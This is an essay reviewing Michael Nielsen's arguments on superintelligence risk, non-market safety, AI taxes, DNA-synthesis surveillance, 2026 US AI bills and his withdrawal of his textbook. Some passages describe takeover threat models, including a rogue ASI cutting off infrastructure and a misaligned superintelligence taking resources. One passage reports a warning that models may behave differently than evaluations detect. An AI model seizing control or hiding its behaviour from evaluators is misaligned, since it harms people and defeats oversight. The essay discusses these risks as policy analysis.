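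A reader reposted Nielsen's talk on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, and several commenters pushed back. One suggested aligning ASI to a principle such as refusing to develop technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The commenter noted that people have often foreseen such dangers, as when physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, so an ASI should be able to foresee them too. This would work only for systems whose builders adopted the principle.

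The same commenter argued that a rogue ASI would need no recipe for ruin, because ordinary robots running the world's infrastructure could agree to cut off what people need to live. Nielsen's framework handles this case less well, because the danger comes from the machines' aims, which alignment addresses directly. Another commenter thought that defences and better institutions offer only temporary protection, while a truly aligned ASI could protect humanity permanently. Someone answered that such an ASI would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. One person accepted part of the argument, writing that alignment was still worth doing but was no longer the top priority.

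Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, made the related objection that if a single ASI is going to dominate the world, its alignment matters more than anything else. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a means to safety, and that the market pays for alignment anyway.

The most serious difficulty is that Nielsen's own remedies need technical alignment, because no court, treaty or inspectorate could manage an ASI without it. For example, a regulator can order a company to keep its ASI away from some line of research, but the order is useless if the company can't make the system obey. Nielsen accepts this, writing in a note to the postscript that safe ASI requires aligned ASI. His claim is about where an additional researcher or dollar would do the most good.

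That claim depends on companies supplying enough alignment by themselves. They have strong reasons to make today's products polite and reliable, but less reason to pay for methods that would still work on a system much cleverer than its testers, because a failure there might stay hidden until it was too late. By Nielsen's own rule, markets do too little to prevent harms of that kind. Some technical alignment is therefore non-market safety, and he accepts that the two categories only partly overlap. There is good evidence that costs fall and that people remove safeguards, fair evidence that alignment attracts customers, and little evidence that alignment research has so far done more harm than good.

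### A tax on danger

A government can change prices when the market rewards the wrong things. Economists' standard tool for externalities is the Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges producers for the damage that each extra unit does to others. A producer then stops when the benefit of one more unit no longer covers its full cost to society. Nielsen proposes an AI danger tax on the same principle. For an ASI that could wipe out humanity, the correct tax would be practically unlimited, which amounts to a ban.

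Such taxes work best when people can see the harm, agree about it and put a price on it. Carbon dioxide meets these conditions only in part. Emissions can be measured, but Nielsen gives the official American estimates of the damage per tonne as roughly $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and over $200 under President Biden. He finds the fourfold gap between Obama's and Biden's estimates even more striking than the gap between the parties. Much of the variation came from choices that measurement can't settle, such as whether to count harm outside the United States and how heavily to discount harm to future generations.

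With AI, the size of the risk is unknown as well as its price. Take an example that is purely illustrative and not Nielsen's, in which a system might cause $10 trillion of harm and the tax equals the harm multiplied by its probability:

| Chance of the harm | Tax |
|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 million |
| One in ten thousand | $1 billion |

A leading AI company would barely notice the smaller tax bill but might change its plans because of the larger one. Nobody can measure the right probability, so the tax would depend on whose guess the government accepted. Nielsen recognises this problem, noting that a system that looks safe may have great dangers that nobody has yet seen, as early 20th-century physics did. He also concedes that the tax would charge harmless users for what criminals do, but replies that those users' purchases fund the development of more dangerous systems.

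Nielsen would start with narrower taxes, such as on security vulnerabilities or misinformation, and learn from them. The tax on vulnerabilities looks more practical, because engineers can count and grade security flaws, whereas a government that taxed misinformation would first have to rule on what is true. He suggests that the rate might be set by a randomly chosen jury, or by a process like the one the Federal Reserve uses to set interest rates. Legal liability, the usual alternative, doesn't require estimating the probability of harm, because the company pays only after the harm occurs. But a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any company, so liability gives companies little reason to limit damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt them.

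### Surveillance that leaves people free

A tax does nothing to stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, so Nielsen considers watching for dangerous activity and intervening before it succeeds. He begins with Jane Jacobs, who argued in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) that streets are safer when many different people keep an eye on them. Fire alarms and nuclear inspectors also make people safer by detecting trouble early. He asks whether a society could watch closely enough to prevent catastrophes while preserving or even strengthening liberal values. He calls a system that would do this "Provably Beneficial Surveillance".

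His fullest example is DNA synthesis. A laboratory can send a company a DNA sequence as a computer file and receive the physical DNA by post. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do roughly 80 per cent of this work. They have voluntarily agreed to check orders against a database of regulated pathogens and to check who their customers are. They also keep records of every order for at least eight years and are not required to encrypt or ever delete them. The companies therefore learn a great deal about their customers' research, and the records would be valuable to spies.

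Nielsen describes three ways in which cryptography could reduce that exposure, some of which a collaboration called SecureDNA has built into a prototype:

- **Encrypted checks.** A central service screens an encrypted version of the order, so it never learns what the customer wants to make. The manufacturer still has to see the sequence in order to produce it.
- **Sealed records.** The company keeps an encrypted copy that it cannot routinely read. If a new pandemic agent later appeared, investigators could look for a match, and an independent authority could supply a key, much as a judge issues a search warrant, to identify who had ordered it.
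- **A secret list.** The list of dangerous sequences stays private, and trusted outsiders can update it without anyone else seeing the change.

Nielsen sees this as a modern form of the separation of powers. Each party learns only what its job requires, and no single party can open everything.

He nevertheless calls the idea a "last resort" and says this was the most unpleasant part of the essay to write. Whoever watches people gains power over them, as Stalin's purges and the East German Stasi showed. People who fear being watched stop experimenting, and he doubts that the world would have had Galileo, Rachel Carson or Martin Luther King without privacy. The watchers may also be the threat. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with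 the investigation. Watchers may also fail to understand what they see. The overseers of an ASI could be as baffled as a 19th-century general shown the Manhattan Project, who would have realised that something important was going on without knowing what it was.

Nielsen still expects any long-run solution to need more and better surveillance. Many people tell him that surveillance on that scale always ends in totalitarianism. He answers that the objection cannot apply to Provably Beneficial Surveillance, which by definition preserves liberal values. That is true, but the definition doesn't show that such surveillance is possible. Cryptography can prove that a screening service is unable to read a DNA order, but not that the authority holding the warrant key is honest or that a future government will leave the rules alone. DNA synthesis is also unusually well suited to surveillance, because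 there are few companies, the product is physical and the danger is specific. Monitoring everything that people might do with an ASI would be far more intrusive.

### Policy as it stands

California nearly enacted a strict AI law before Nielsen published his essay. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. Nielsen did not judge the bill itself, but wrote that its opponents had made some good points, which often improved it, along with some "outright lies". He expected to see the same tactics again.

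A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Several leading companies already published such frameworks, so that requirement mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are closer to non-market safety, because a company rarely profits from disclosing its own failures.

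DNA screening fits Nielsen's argument better than either bill, since it protects the surrounding world whichever AI system someone uses. It is also non-market safety in his sense, because checks cost money and a supplier that skips them can charge less. In 2024 the United States adopted a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it didn't cover purchases made with private money. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, but none had appeared by the deadline.

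Nielsen "weakly" believes that open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, make the world safer on balance as long as companies and governments are also building secret ones. Outsiders can test an open model freely, and the public can see what it does. By 2025 Nielsen described himself as somewhat reluctantly in favour of open models. This is in tension with his warning that capabilities spread, but he thinks know-how would spread anyway, so closing the models would lose this scrutiny and gain little.

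The American dispute over Chinese open models in 2026 has mostly been about who makes them. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the findings of a joint investigation with the Homeland Security Committee. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which was cheap and worked well but later cost billions to remove. One of their main recommendations is to build an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

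Releasing American open models might reduce dependence on China, but it would not slow the spread of capabilities, since those models would be just as available to a doomsday cult. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. If so, downloading and testing a model gives less protection than Nielsen hopes.

Congress has been slower with rules for the most advanced systems. In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That same week, a coalition including the advocacy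 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding government standards.

Nielsen predicted that companies would resist safety measures that ran against their interests. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. His reading fits Nielsen's prediction, but it is one journalist's view of one draft.

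*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
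| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would supply some non-market safety, because no company profits in the short term from letting a regulator stop its product. FRONTIER would supply the least, since its regulator could block a model but would have no binding standards to enforce. But they deal mainly with AI developers, and all three would do little to strengthen the world's other defences.

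The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Nielsen's wish for governance to set the timetable. The government's AI testing centre could order companies to keep capability growth within limits and humans meaningfully in charge, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

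## Can one take the danger seriously and remain an optimist?

Nielsen's remedies are incomplete, and two years later the laws closest to them are still drafts and bills. A reader who accepts his premise might reasonably despair, but Nielsen thinks that would be a practical mistake, because optimists, who have the vision and drive to act, make the future. He adds that they tend to make good futures if they are wise enough to study the danger closely and then work to overcome it, and bad ones if they foolishly stay cheerful by denying it. He admits that pessimism is easier for anyone who believes in recipes for ruin.

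### Two camps and their best arguments

Accelerationists want ASI built faster and deny or play down its risk. Decelerationists think the risk is considerable and see little remedy except stopping or slowing development. Nielsen complains that accelerationists treat safety as easy, or as someone else's job, and that some of them celebrated when OpenAI's safety team fell apart in 2024. He compares them to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. The comparison assumes that the risk from ASI is serious, which accelerationists dispute.

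Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argues for technological optimism in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He says that technology is the main source of rising living standards and that AI could prevent a great many deaths from disease and accidents. He calls the deaths that would result from slowing AI "a form of murder". He also thinks that excessive caution about nuclear power was among the worst mistakes of his lifetime. Nielsen accepts that delay does real harm. But Andreessen treats "existential risk" as a slogan of technology's enemies and never estimates it, so he leaves out the people who might die if AI is developed too quickly. Even a small chance of human extinction could outweigh the lives lost to delay.

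The leading argument for a halt appeared after the essay, in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". They argue that because engineers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, nobody can reliably choose or check what goals a system ends up with. They expect that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would take the resources people need, and that people couldn't stop it. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence and puts powerful computer chips under international monitoring.

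Nielsen sees "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none. He read a book about nuclear winter when he was about fourteen and grew up thinking nuclear war was likely. His teachers expected other disasters, such as overpopulation and oil running out. In his twenties he noticed that many of the predictions had not come true, and he concluded that very few people foresee how a civilisation will solve its problems.

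This is a fair warning to anyone who has given up, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They think alignment could be solved eventually, and object to gambling everyone's life on solving it in time. Someone who assumes it will be solved in time could be just as guilty of hubris.

Nielsen also finds a failure of imagination on both sides. Decelerationists demand a concrete path to safety and accelerationists a concrete path to doom, but neither side can meet the other's demand. He thinks both worries are fair but neither is decisive. The stakes are uneven, though, because people could still build ASI after a delay but could not undo an extinction.

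Nielsen admits that his portraits are caricatures of loose, fast-changing movements. He uses them to separate beliefs about how large the danger is from beliefs about how much anyone can do about it, which people often conflate. Someone can believe both that the danger is large and that people can do a lot about it, and Nielsen wants to develop this position.

### Coceleration and its neighbours

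Nielsen describes a position that combines the two, which he calls coceleration. It means advancing safety and capabilities together, as long as safety stays sufficient. A cocelerationist agrees with decelerationists that the default outcome is probably very bad, and with accelerationists that artificial superintelligence has enormous promise. The cocelerationist also sees excessive caution, overbearing regulators and tyranny as dangers. Nielsen was a decelerationist by instinct when he began thinking hard about AI safety. Eighteen months later, in December 2024, he cautiously endorsed coceleration as "at least worth developing in detail".

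Coceleration differs from acceleration in requiring sufficient safety. The two might look much the same while safety keeps up with capabilities, but when safety falls behind, a cocelerationist has to hold capabilities back. Nielsen doesn't say who would judge whether safety is sufficient, or how.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed something similar in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". Buterin wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. His reason is partly political, as he thinks small communities can look after themselves without a powerful protector when defence is easy.

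Buterin is more specific than Nielsen about what to build, and more worried about who ends up in control. Nielsen is stricter about capabilities, since he makes their progress conditional on safety. In January 2025 Buterin moved closer to Nielsen's view. He suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, the world should have a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Defensive technology cannot protect against a dominant recipe for ruin, so both men would have to rely on restraint in that case.

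In a 2022 paper called "Techno-optimism", the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. He considers five objections, including that people soon get used to each improvement and that technology is never enough by itself. He concludes that the strong forms of the view cannot be defended, but that a modest form, based on what people can achieve by acting together, may be.

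Wise optimism is closely related to Danaher's modest form, because both concern what people could do rather than what will happen. This makes it resilient, perhaps too resilient, since bad news can't easily refute a resolution to keep trying the way it can refute a forecast. A person could therefore remain this kind of optimist at almost any odds.

### Imagination before prediction

Much writing about AI safety focuses on timelines and probabilities of doom. Nielsen thinks this makes the writer an outsider watching events, even though people are collectively deciding whether and when to build ASI. Prediction also depends on imagination, since nobody would be forecasting AGI if Alan Turing and others had not first imagined it.

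He therefore spends the middle of the essay imagining good futures, without claiming that they will happen. He pictures new kinds of mind and experience, matter that people can program, an end to hunger and ageing, and humans living alongside many other sentient beings. The sun puts out more than ten trillion times the energy that people use, which leaves plenty of room for growth. Nielsen finds his sketch vague and too concerned with technology, and he says imagining new forms of meaning or social life is harder.

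He suggests inventing better "hyper-entities" as one way to improve such visions. A hyper-entity is an imagined future object that someone has described clearly enough for other people to work towards it. Lasers, contraceptive pills and international law were once hyper-entities, and a city on Mars still is. A dragon is not a hyper-entity, because nobody expects one to exist in the future, but a genetically engineered dragon would qualify.

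AGI is his main example of a hyper-entity. At some San Francisco parties he has met people who organise their lives around AGI, though it doesn't yet exist. He calls this shared belief the most valuable accelerant for AGI, and thinks AGI would take considerably longer to arrive if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War. To get better hyper-entities, he would create a journal or a prize for "vision papers", which explore a possibility without offering data or proofs, as Turing's paper on machine intelligence did. He expects the best ideas to come from basic science rather than science fiction, because science fiction writers put a good story ahead of what could exist.

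Nielsen argues persuasively that shared goals steer effort, but he probably overstates how much belief matters. He lists world government as a hyper-entity, yet generations of believers have not brought it much closer. AGI has attracted money partly because AI systems kept improving and customers paid for them.

### Two worlds and one condition

Nielsen introduces two broad choices for humanity by describing a motorcyclist who sees a chasm ahead. The rider would normally brake, but if the motorbike is going fast enough and the chasm is close, the best chance may be to jump.

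In the posthuman world, people gradually give up much of their power to AGIs and then ASIs, which take over more and more of the work of keeping everyone safe. Nielsen calls this path dangerous and says it would need a major expansion of non-market safety. In the precautionary world, humanity slows down radically and limits ASI, synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and whatever else emerges, while trying to preserve freedom and abundance.

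Nielsen says little more about the precautionary world and calls this "a significant shortcoming of this essay". He suspects the best ideas for it would come partly from followers of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. He also wonders whether such a world would stagnate and then collapse. He has little patience with people who say slowing down is impossible because China would never agree, and notes that China banned leaded petrol because it decided the ban was in its own interest.

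Nielsen's first instinct was to choose the precautionary world. By the end of the essay he thought both worlds were dangerous, and that for now many of the best actions would help in either. He would have chosen the posthuman world if he had been confident that the organisations trying to build it put non-market safety first, but he was not.

He wanted to see companies make real sacrifices for safety now, including giving up some growth. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had not kept their word. OpenAI had promised to be open, remain a non-profit and answer to a board that put humanity above profit, and Anthropic had said it would focus on research, not products that drove the market.

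Nielsen therefore closes by advising readers to work on non-market safety and on differential technological development, which might mean working on climate, biosafety or nuclear safety. He advises against working for AGI organisations that make no major sacrifices for non-market safety, and he doubts that any of the major companies makes such sacrifices. He had "desperately wanted" to reach the opposite conclusion and go back to AI, which would have been more fun and better paid.

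Nielsen ends with a story from Richard Feynman, who came home from the Manhattan Project and thought people building bridges were crazy, because he expected bombs to destroy everything soon. Almost forty years later, Feynman was glad they had carried on. The story is encouraging, but Feynman could tell it only because the war he feared had not happened.

### From "Which Future?" to the withdrawal

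In February 2026, Nielsen said in *Which Future?*, "I remain an optimist!" He had little confidence in the path OpenAI and Anthropic were taking, but he was still tempted to work on ASI and wondered whether that might be the only way to help create a good future.

Nielsen offered two physicists as models. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb, and later co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about the nuclear treaties. John Wheeler lost his brother in the war, regretted only that the atomic bomb had not come sooner, and then worked on the hydrogen bomb. Nielsen thought Rotblat was right, but he wasn't completely certain.

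Nine months later he followed Rotblat's example in a small way. On 27 November 2026 he took *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* offline and replaced it with a signed note. Winer (2026), in *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years*, reports that Nielsen deleted the book's code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, at almost the same time. The book's licence lets anyone share it for non-commercial purposes, and other users had already made more than 7,000 copies of the code, so the withdrawal is mostly symbolic. The book had been influential, though, and both Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, credit it with helping them into the field.

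In the note, Nielsen says his views changed because AI advanced much faster than he expected. He thinks he was largely right in 2015 that neural networks would lead to AGI with a modest number of further ideas, but that he badly underestimated investment. He had expected investors to put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI by the mid-2020s, or perhaps billions, and he now expects hundreds of billions and probably trillions. About a thousand times more money buys ten more doublings of computing power, which he reckons brought AGI 15 to 20 years closer, leaving society that much less time to prepare.

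### Eight hundred million lives

Many people who build advanced AI believe it could be catastrophic, but say it is better for them to build it than for someone else to do so. Nielsen restates their argument in numbers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everybody, the expected death toll is 800 million out of about eight billion people, and anyone who helps to build it seems to be contributing to those deaths. But if someone will build it anyway, and a more responsible company can cut the risk to 9 per cent, joining that company saves 80 million lives in expectation.

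Nielsen calls this argument "horrific" but grants it some surface plausibility. It holds only if the company lowers the risk. If the company instead speeds up the race and raises the risk to 11 per cent, the same arithmetic gives 80 million extra deaths. Nobody can measure a difference of one percentage point either way, so the dispute is about who has the burden of proof.

Nielsen puts the burden of proof on the AI labs. He asks whether an independent jury representing humanity would find that a person's work was truly reducing the risk, and he thinks it would say no for all or almost all the people now working on frontier AI. Neither good intentions nor technical alignment would satisfy the jury, and he thinks alignment mostly speeds up the race. His best reason for putting the burden on the labs is that the rest of humanity never agreed to the odds the labs themselves describe, whereas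 someone who jumps off a cliff in a wingsuit chooses the danger.

Those odds are for different outcomes, although the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Nielsen cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose estimate of 10 to 25 per cent was for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, which need not kill everyone. Nielsen acknowledges that he has simplified.

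Much of his evidence against the labs is broken promises. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not guarantee safety, and in 2026 it dropped the pledge. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also said in 2023 that it held back some research to avoid speeding up AI, but it later promoted its Claude 3 models as leading the frontier.

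Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent testing organisation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) similarly wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. All this is good evidence that competition defeats voluntary restraint, as Nielsen predicted, but weaker evidence that the world would be safer if the most cautious company closed.

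### What the labs say

Nielsen quotes the defence that Amodei and Anthropic had already made. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," Amodei wrote in 2026. He added that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to less careful developers.

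Amodei, like Nielsen, places himself between the camps. Semafor reports that his 19,000-word essay of 2026 warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. He wants democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army cuts down his forest. He and Nielsen agree that institutions are far too slow. Amodei hopes to speed them up while his company keeps building AI, but Nielsen wants AI development to slow down.

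Nielsen writes that Amodei comes across as a match-seller who thinks he should also be the fire chief. Nielsen rejects the argument that democracies must build AI before authoritarian powers do, because winning that race would only mean that a democracy leads humanity into disaster first. Winning would not give back the lost time, so he thinks the only way to win is mutual restraint, which people have put far less effort into achieving than they have put into AI.

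The labs' reply is strongest when applied to a company acting alone. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the world would lose a relatively cautious developer and might gain very little time. Nielsen's case therefore depends on many companies and countries showing restraint, which resignations could encourage but not achieve alone.

### Reactions, and a similar appeal

Winer reports that by the next morning, a discussion of the withdrawal on the technology forum Hacker News had passed 300 comments. The commenter nescio13 called the withdrawal "a bit late in the day" and thought that Nielsen's explanation of the danger mattered more. nescio13 added that people who leave governance and policy to someone else will probably find that nobody handles them.

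Seven weeks earlier Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had made a similar but gentler appeal in an open letter to AI researchers, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He grants that there are "real reasons to continue" at the labs, where staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just given speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, and says that they don't act like people who believe they have a choice.

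Unlike Nielsen, Bengio offers people who leave somewhere to go, so he is also recruiting. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. LawZero has no shareholders to satisfy, but its project is largely technical. By Nielsen's reasoning, it could succeed and still leave the rest of the world undefended.

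### A change of mind, or the same condition?

In 2024 Nielsen thought it "short-sighted and reflexive" to take his textbook offline. By November 2026 he had spent more than three years on the underlying questions, so he could take it offline without contradicting himself. He also bases his advice about jobs on his old advice, applied to newer evidence. He had made an exception for companies that sacrificed enough for safety, and he now says no frontier lab would come "remotely close" to passing his test. Even the call to slow down fits coceleration, which allows capabilities to advance only while safety is sufficient.

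Nielsen's stance has changed more than his principles. In 2024 he planned conceptual research that would be useful in either world and doubted he would get strongly involved in policy. Now he tells people who work on AI to work on slowing it down, and to oppose the labs and everyone who supports them. He still says that AI has done more good than harm so far and that a significant slowdown would have large downsides.

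This brings him much closer to the decelerationists and makes the gap he admitted in the essay more serious. He hasn't said who would enforce a slowdown, how long it should last or what would have to be true before development could speed up again. Although he recommends slowing down, he has still given the most detail about the world we might reach after getting through the danger.
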